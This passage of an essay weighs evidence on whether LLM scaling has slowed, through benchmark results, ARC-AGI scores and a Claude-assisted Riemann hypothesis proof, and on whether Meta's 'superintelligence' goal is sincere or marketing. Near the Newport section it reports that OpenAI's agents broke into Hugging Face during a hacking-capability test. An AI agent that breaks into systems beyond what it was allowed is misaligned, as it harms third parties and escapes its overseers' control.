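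This supports Marcus's narrower claim that more text would not be enough. It does not show that GPT-4.5 fell below the scaling curve, since a company can shift spending from pre-training to post-training simply because post-training now improves models more per dollar.

### The replies from the labs

In November 2024, after press reports that the newest models were improving less than the labs had hoped, Altman posted "there is no wall" on X without offering any data. After GPT-5's release, he told reporters that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Outsiders could not check this claim at the time.

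When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, a leader of the Gemini project, attributed its gains to better pre-training and post-training. He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight".

Vinyals has an obvious interest in saying so, but he was also in a position to know. His statement is good evidence that pre-training was still producing gains. It is weaker evidence for scaling, because pre-training can improve through better data or better design as well as more computing power.

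Epoch had predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once it learned to scale post-training. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it released in September 2026, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That fits the prediction, although the phrase doesn't specify how much computing power OpenAI used.

### Weak results at Meta and xAI

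In March 2026, Marcus's *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* added two more cases. Meta's latest model was "good but not great", and Musk had conceded that xAI "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding. Marcus described the two efforts as among the most expensive scientific experiments in history and said both had failed.

To test scaling, a company would have to change the amount of computing power and keep everything else the same. These models were not such a test, because Meta and xAI differed from their rivals in staff, data, management and much else, and insiders have blamed those differences. Musk blamed how xAI was built. LeCun said that Meta's product teams had passed over new ideas for safe and proven ones, and that many people had left.

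Meanwhile, models from companies using broadly the same methods kept improving. Two months after Marcus's post, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that METR's tasks could no longer measure such long horizons. If LLMs had hit a general limit, Anthropic should have hit it too.

Marcus's cases are evidence against the view that money and chips are enough, since Meta and xAI had plenty of both. But those companies may have failed only because they lacked expertise, and other companies' successes make that the more likely explanation.

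### Benchmarks up to December 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test on which Marcus had faulted GPT-5, then rose quickly. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By December, according to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, more than double Grok 4's score at a similar price. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

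Some of this probably reflects work aimed at the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system by Poetiq that gets an LLM to write a program for each puzzle, runs it, checks the result and fixes the errors. An observer objected that this method might not work on real tasks. Small systems have also improved. The winner of ARC Prize's 2026 contest for programs that can run offline scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, credits symbolic reasoning and methods that let a system adapt while it works on a puzzle. Marcus could reasonably cite some of that progress as support for his view.

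The newer ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software around it and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Constantin (2026) takes the skeptical view in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's software added about 37 points, so the 99.9% overstates what the model does by itself. But the rise from under 1% to 62.7% on the standard setup is still very large.

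The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous record, set two months earlier by GPT-6 Astra, was 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or two to three points every two months. The five-point jump is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, though a single jump doesn't establish a new trend.

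All of these figures measure progress over time, but diminishing returns concern progress per unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold each year. Steady gains that require five times as much computing power every year are diminishing returns in the sense the scaling laws describe. Benchmark results since 2025 have mostly refuted a different claim, that the models had stopped getting much better.

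### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Numbers near x are prime with a frequency of about 1/ln(x), and adding up those frequencies gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n. The hypothesis limits the error in that estimate to roughly √n. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof covers a more general version of the hypothesis and runs to 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

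Marcus called the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing", but in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) he also gave several reasons not to see it as AGI. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI, guided the work for months. He and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it, and answers in those fields are much harder to check. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, an impressive feat that did not generalize to much else.

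Marcus is right that this is not AGI, since Claude needed months of expert guidance. His point about checking is also good, and fits METR's finding that models do worse when a program cannot score the work. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. Lean can reject a bad step, but someone or something still has to think of the good ones. Claude's training data contained no proof of the hypothesis to imitate, so the result also seems to conflict with the idea that neural networks fail on unfamiliar cases.

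Marcus had been more open a month earlier, when OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model. He wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could just be a clever use of the proof checker Lean with no generality. OpenAI had not disclosed how often the system failed or whether it went back and forth with Lean, and Marcus argued that nobody could tell which it was without those details.

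### Where the models still fall short

O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026 but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It also generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model. This matters most if "diminishing returns" means that the gains aren't worth the money. The price is trivial for a mathematical proof but far too much for a routine customer question.

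Benchmark scores also do not translate directly into useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Reliability may be the critics' best remaining point. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026), collects 544 questions that are easy for people, adapted from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

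Part of that fall is arithmetic. A model that makes random mistakes 3% of the time would get a question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time. But the mistakes were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. Marcus had noticed something similar in August 2025, when GPT-5 got several of his first questions right and "only fell apart altogether" once he tried it on images.

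## Whether "superintelligence" names a research goal or is marketing

Companies can build better models without making clear what they mean by "superintelligence." Some critics say the word is empty, and others say companies use it to raise money and hire staff. Still others say Meta has given the name of a real goal to something much smaller. People often combine these complaints, but the first and third conflict, because critics can accuse Zuckerberg of aiming for less than superintelligence only if the word means something.

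### Whether the word has a meaning

The word "superintelligence" depends on a comparison between humans and machines. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell said in 2024 that intelligence is "not a single value" and that people will probably never agree on how to make that comparison (quoted in Edwards, 2025, *After AI setbacks, Meta bets billions on undefined “superintelligence”*). She predicted that powerful men with investments in AI would declare it smarter than humans anyway. Edwards writes that AI assistants are already superintelligent by some narrow definitions, since they can research and write a report faster than any person, though they can also make mistakes faster.

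In a NeurIPS keynote, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that optimists and doomsayers alike focus too much on AGI or superintelligence as the pivotal moment. She said that generative AI works differently from human intelligence, and that seeing it as a human on a chip slowly getting smarter is like seeing cars as "mere horseless carriages".

Mitchell's objection is stronger against AGI than against superintelligence in its strictest sense. Suppose a system is better than a lawyer at finding precedents but worse at judging a witness. Whether it is smarter than the lawyer depends on how much each skill counts, and there is no agreed way to decide that. But a system that was better at everything would be smarter however the skills were weighted. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* uses this strict definition, which excludes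 a system that falls short in even one skill. Loosening the definition to "nearly every domain" brings back the problem of weighting skills. So the word has a meaning, but it doesn't help much in judging how close anyone has come to superintelligence.

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, argues in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (2025) that "superintelligence" is a new name for AGI, which Silicon Valley repackaged because the old term had gone stale after a decade of hype. If so, "superintelligence" is as vague as "AGI". Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, lists definitions of AGI that range from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear threshold and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads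 over the long term.

Karpf may be right about why executives changed their vocabulary, but the word was already in use by 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*. Some executives also treat AGI and superintelligence as separate goals. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank invests heavily in AI, as saying that AGI is coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence comes after it. A second goal is also useful to someone raising money, because it leaves something to promise once people expect the first.

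### The word as a sales pitch

Edwards suspects that superintelligence will never be objectively defined, but that the label is probably "a sure-fire winner" for attracting investment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also says claims about superintelligence are central to the companies' pitch to investors.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is a clearer case of this than Meta, because it plans to sell no other product before superintelligence. AI Now cites a Wall Street Journal headline from March 2025 that put the company's value at $30 billion. Investors had no product to assess, so they were paying for the goal and the reputations of the people pursuing it.

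Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, joked that the company was bound to succeed, because "superintelligence that is never achieved is guaranteed to be safe". The joke assumes that the company will never build superintelligence, so it isn't evidence for that claim. Still, the promise is convenient for the company, because without a deadline or an intermediate product, it is hard to say when it has failed. However, refusing to sell anything in the meantime would be a strange choice for a founder who did not take the goal seriously.

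Some critics think the pitch also has a political purpose. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* excerpts a Noema magazine essay arguing that talk of superintelligence turns immediate questions about corporate accountability and lost jobs into abstract puzzles about consciousness and control.

Meta's history is another reason for suspicion. *Meta’s “AI superintelligence” effort sounds just like its failed “metaverse”* (Orland, 2025) compares Zuckerberg's memo with his 2021 keynote on the metaverse, a virtual world he expected to become the basis of the next internet. He renamed the company after it and promised that teleporting around it would be like clicking a link. Nearly four years later, after roughly $60 billion in losses, even enthusiasts called Meta's Horizon Worlds lonely and empty. Evans (2025) counts about half a dozen manifestos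 in which Zuckerberg has changed the company's mission.

Orland concedes that AI differs from the metaverse in important ways. Zuckerberg claimed a billion monthly users for Meta's AI products, and Meta's programmers reportedly used AI coding tools regularly, whereas employees had avoided the metaverse tools. The comparison is good evidence that Zuckerberg's forecasts can be badly wrong, but poor evidence that he does not believe them, since he kept funding the metaverse for years while few people used it.

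### Smart glasses where rivals promise science

Transformer makes almost the opposite complaint to Mitchell's. It treats superintelligence as a coherent goal, but one that Zuckerberg doesn't really believe in or understand. Other AI executives talk about superintelligence curing cancer or colonizing Mars, but Zuckerberg, Transformer writes, "offers us smart glasses." Transformer also repeats a report that, when recruiting, he talks about how good a self-improving AI would become at recommending Reels, Instagram's short videos.

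Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found a problem with the letter's contrast between empowering individuals and automating their work. If Meta gives everyone a personal superintelligence, business owners will have one too, and they will use it to automate other people's jobs if they can.

The remark about smart glasses is a little unfair to the letter. In the version that Meta published, Zuckerberg also expected AI to lead to discoveries "that aren't imaginable today" and was extremely optimistic that superintelligence would speed up human progress. He thought its personal uses might matter even more, because of a historical trend. Two hundred years ago, he wrote, 90% of people farmed to survive, and as technology freed them from that, they spent more time on culture, relationships and enjoying life. He expected AI to continue the trend, with people spending less time in office software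 and more time "creating and connecting". This is a coherent view of what people might want from superintelligence, though it also favors the kind of product Meta already makes.

Max Kesin, who works on machine learning at Meta, told Transformer that Zuckerberg is "more interesting/thoughtful internally". Kesin has seen more of him than most critics have, but he works for Zuckerberg and gave no examples. Others suggested to Transformer that Zuckerberg understands the larger possibilities and plays them down to reassure investors. In that case, "superintelligence" would be closer to what he believes than his modest public vision, which would be the marketing.

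Zuckerberg said more about science in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, where he wrote that superintelligence's greatest contribution would be invention rather than automation, and that AI would work for weeks or months at a time to test hypotheses. But his most impressive scientific example comes from Biohub, the biology research organization that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, founded outside Meta. His example of research at Meta is the design of crystal structures for augmented-reality glasses. He uses his own agent to watch him exercise and to plan recipes for baking with his daughter.

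404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future in Zuckerberg's essay as good mainly for Meta. The essay did ask for policies that would help the company. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Zuckerberg defended distillation, the practice of training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, while Meta was struggling to keep up with its rivals. They also quote Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, who asked how anyone could control something so much more capable than people. Unlike critics who consider superintelligence only a slogan, Aguirre is alarmed because he thinks Meta might build it.

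### Marcus and Newport

Marcus does not think superintelligence is a meaningless goal. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that LLMs will probably never bring about the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could. In his New York Times essay, he attacked the idea that superintelligence was *imminent*. In February 2025, he complained that companies and investors had put around half a trillion dollars into scaling, a premise he thought was wrong.

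That year, Marcus attacked the industry's talk of superintelligence in general and criticized Meta mainly over Llama 4. His March 2026 post on Meta and xAI came closer to judging the new lab, but it was about scaling, not the lab's name. So although he is the best-known critic of superintelligence talk, he is not a good source for the claim that Meta chose the word cynically.

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport extends the criticism to OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that the labs avoid the difficulty by saying their models will work out how to build better versions of themselves. But he thinks many people at the labs are sincere, and that this makes them dangerous. In his example, from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's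 agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Newport argues that OpenAI took reckless risks because it saw the test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He allows that OpenAI's interest in going public may have played a part, but says conversations with people connected to the companies have persuaded him that ideology matters more.

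Newport names none of those people, so it is hard to judge what they told him. But he is a critic with no wish to flatter the labs, which makes his testimony that people there mean what they say more credible than an executive's. If he is right, the charge that superintelligence is just marketing is wrong about many of the people at OpenAI and Anthropic, even if they are completely wrong about what they can build.

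### Evidence about motives

Karpf points out that Meta's shares rose almost 10% after the letter, so that "in one narrow sense, it is working". But Meta reported its quarterly results the same day. Forrester's *Meta* (2025), a research firm's note from that day, mentions that the earnings call was still to come. We therefore can't infer from the rise how investors reacted to the letter, and good results are at least as likely to have caused it.

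Three weeks later Wang reorganized the lab. *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he told employees in an email that the new structure would let Meta "reach superintelligence with more velocity". In a nervous market, Meta's shares fell more than 2% that day and then recovered most of the loss. The email is better evidence than the share price because it suggests that Meta's managers used the word among themselves as well as in public, although it doesn't show what they meant by it.

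Goldman describes the lab as an extension of Meta's product business, since advertising brings in nearly all of the company's revenue and investors mostly want products that sell more ads. Forrester analyst Mike Proulx disagreed. He told her that Meta was focused on building the most powerful models, "period", and that superintelligence gave the company a goal to rally around.

By late 2026, investors had been pressing Meta for proof that its AI investments would pay off, according to 凤凰网's *Meta重大人事变动！扎克伯格的首席战略官也走了* (2026). In the third quarter, Meta's revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, but its operating profit fell 37% to about $13 billion. Zuckerberg could have used the word "superintelligence" to please shareholders while spending much less, which suggests that pleasing them was not his only aim.

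The word "superintelligence" seems aimed more at recruits than at shareholders. According to Futurism, which cites Bloomberg, Zuckerberg told AI developers that Meta's advertising income would free them from investors' scrutiny. The high pay is weak evidence about his motives, because a company would pay a great deal for the few people who know how to train the best models whether it wanted to build superintelligence or a better chatbot.

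Meta's talk of superintelligence and its large pay offers did not persuade everyone it tried to hire. Transformer cites a Wired report that Meta made offers to more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, including one of over $1 billion, and that none had accepted. Benjamin Mann explained the appeal of staying at Anthropic by saying, "My best case at Meta is we make money."

Mann was speaking for a competitor, and other critics have interests too. LeCun's new company is a bet that LLMs are the wrong method, and Marcus's reputation depends partly on being right about neurosymbolic AI. These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims, as one would check Zuckerberg's, but they don't make the claims wrong.

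### Departures and LeCun's criticism of Wang

eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta’s $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* (2026) reports that at least eight key employees left Meta's superintelligence lab within two months of its launch, and that two of them, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI. It gives Meta's retention rate for AI staff as 64%, against 78% at Google DeepMind, but doesn't date either figure, so Meta's may partly cover the period before the lab existed.

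LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025, told the Financial Times that Wang had "no experience with research" and predicted that more people would leave. Inexperience was a reasonable worry about the head of a research lab, and LeCun knew Meta's research better than almost anyone. But he had also lost an internal argument about which method to pursue.

Some of the later departures look less like a protest. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch put off leaving until Meta had successfully launched Muse. Rohit Patel, a director in the lab, left after eight years at Meta to start a small AI company, according to Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby*. Meanwhile the lab was still attracting well-known researchers, including Luke Metz, who had already moved from Thinking Machines back to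 OpenAI earlier that year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). With people changing labs this often, a list of departures from Meta is weak evidence about whether its staff believe in the goal.

### The Muse models

The models are a better guide to whether Wang's lab can do the work. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, its first model after the rebuilding. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it Meta's most credible model yet and said that Wang had begun "to eke out results".

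Muse Wonder followed in October, along with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reports that Meta's model came two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, on an index of tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself. Meta's own comparisons were mixed. Muse Wonder Full passed 13.1% of tasks on a strict test of legal work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 8.6%, but scored 59% on rebuilding a complete program from scratch, behind Opus 5.5 at 70.5%. Meta warned that it might not have set up its competitors' models in the best way.

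In his memo, Zuckerberg expected Meta to reach the frontier in roughly a year, and it was close after about 15 months. This somewhat weakens LeCun's worry about Wang's inexperience, although Meta has caught up with its rivals without clearly passing them.

Meta's launch post for Muse Wonder calls the model "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". The post supports this mostly with product features, such as remembering what a user has told it, continuing to work when a task gets difficult, and helping with an insurance claim or a wedding seating plan. These are much like the uses in the 2025 letter. Zuckerberg seems to have described fairly accurately what Meta was going to build, but used a name for it that implied far more.

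One result in the post is more relevant to general intelligence. Meta compared its models on the kinds of tasks it had targeted late in training and on kinds it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend from an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, predicted. Meta attributes this to starting from a larger, stronger model. If that is right, scale helps with the weakness Marcus has emphasized since 1998. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, and a model that improves on untargeted ones can still do far worse than a person.

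A good product does not show whether Meta is also pursuing superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic sell assistants too, and the income helps to pay for their research, but a company that only wanted a better assistant would need much the same model. The letter's claim that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves would be stronger evidence of a larger goal, because better advertising or shopping help does not require an AI that can do AI research. However, Zuckerberg gave no measurements of this improvement.
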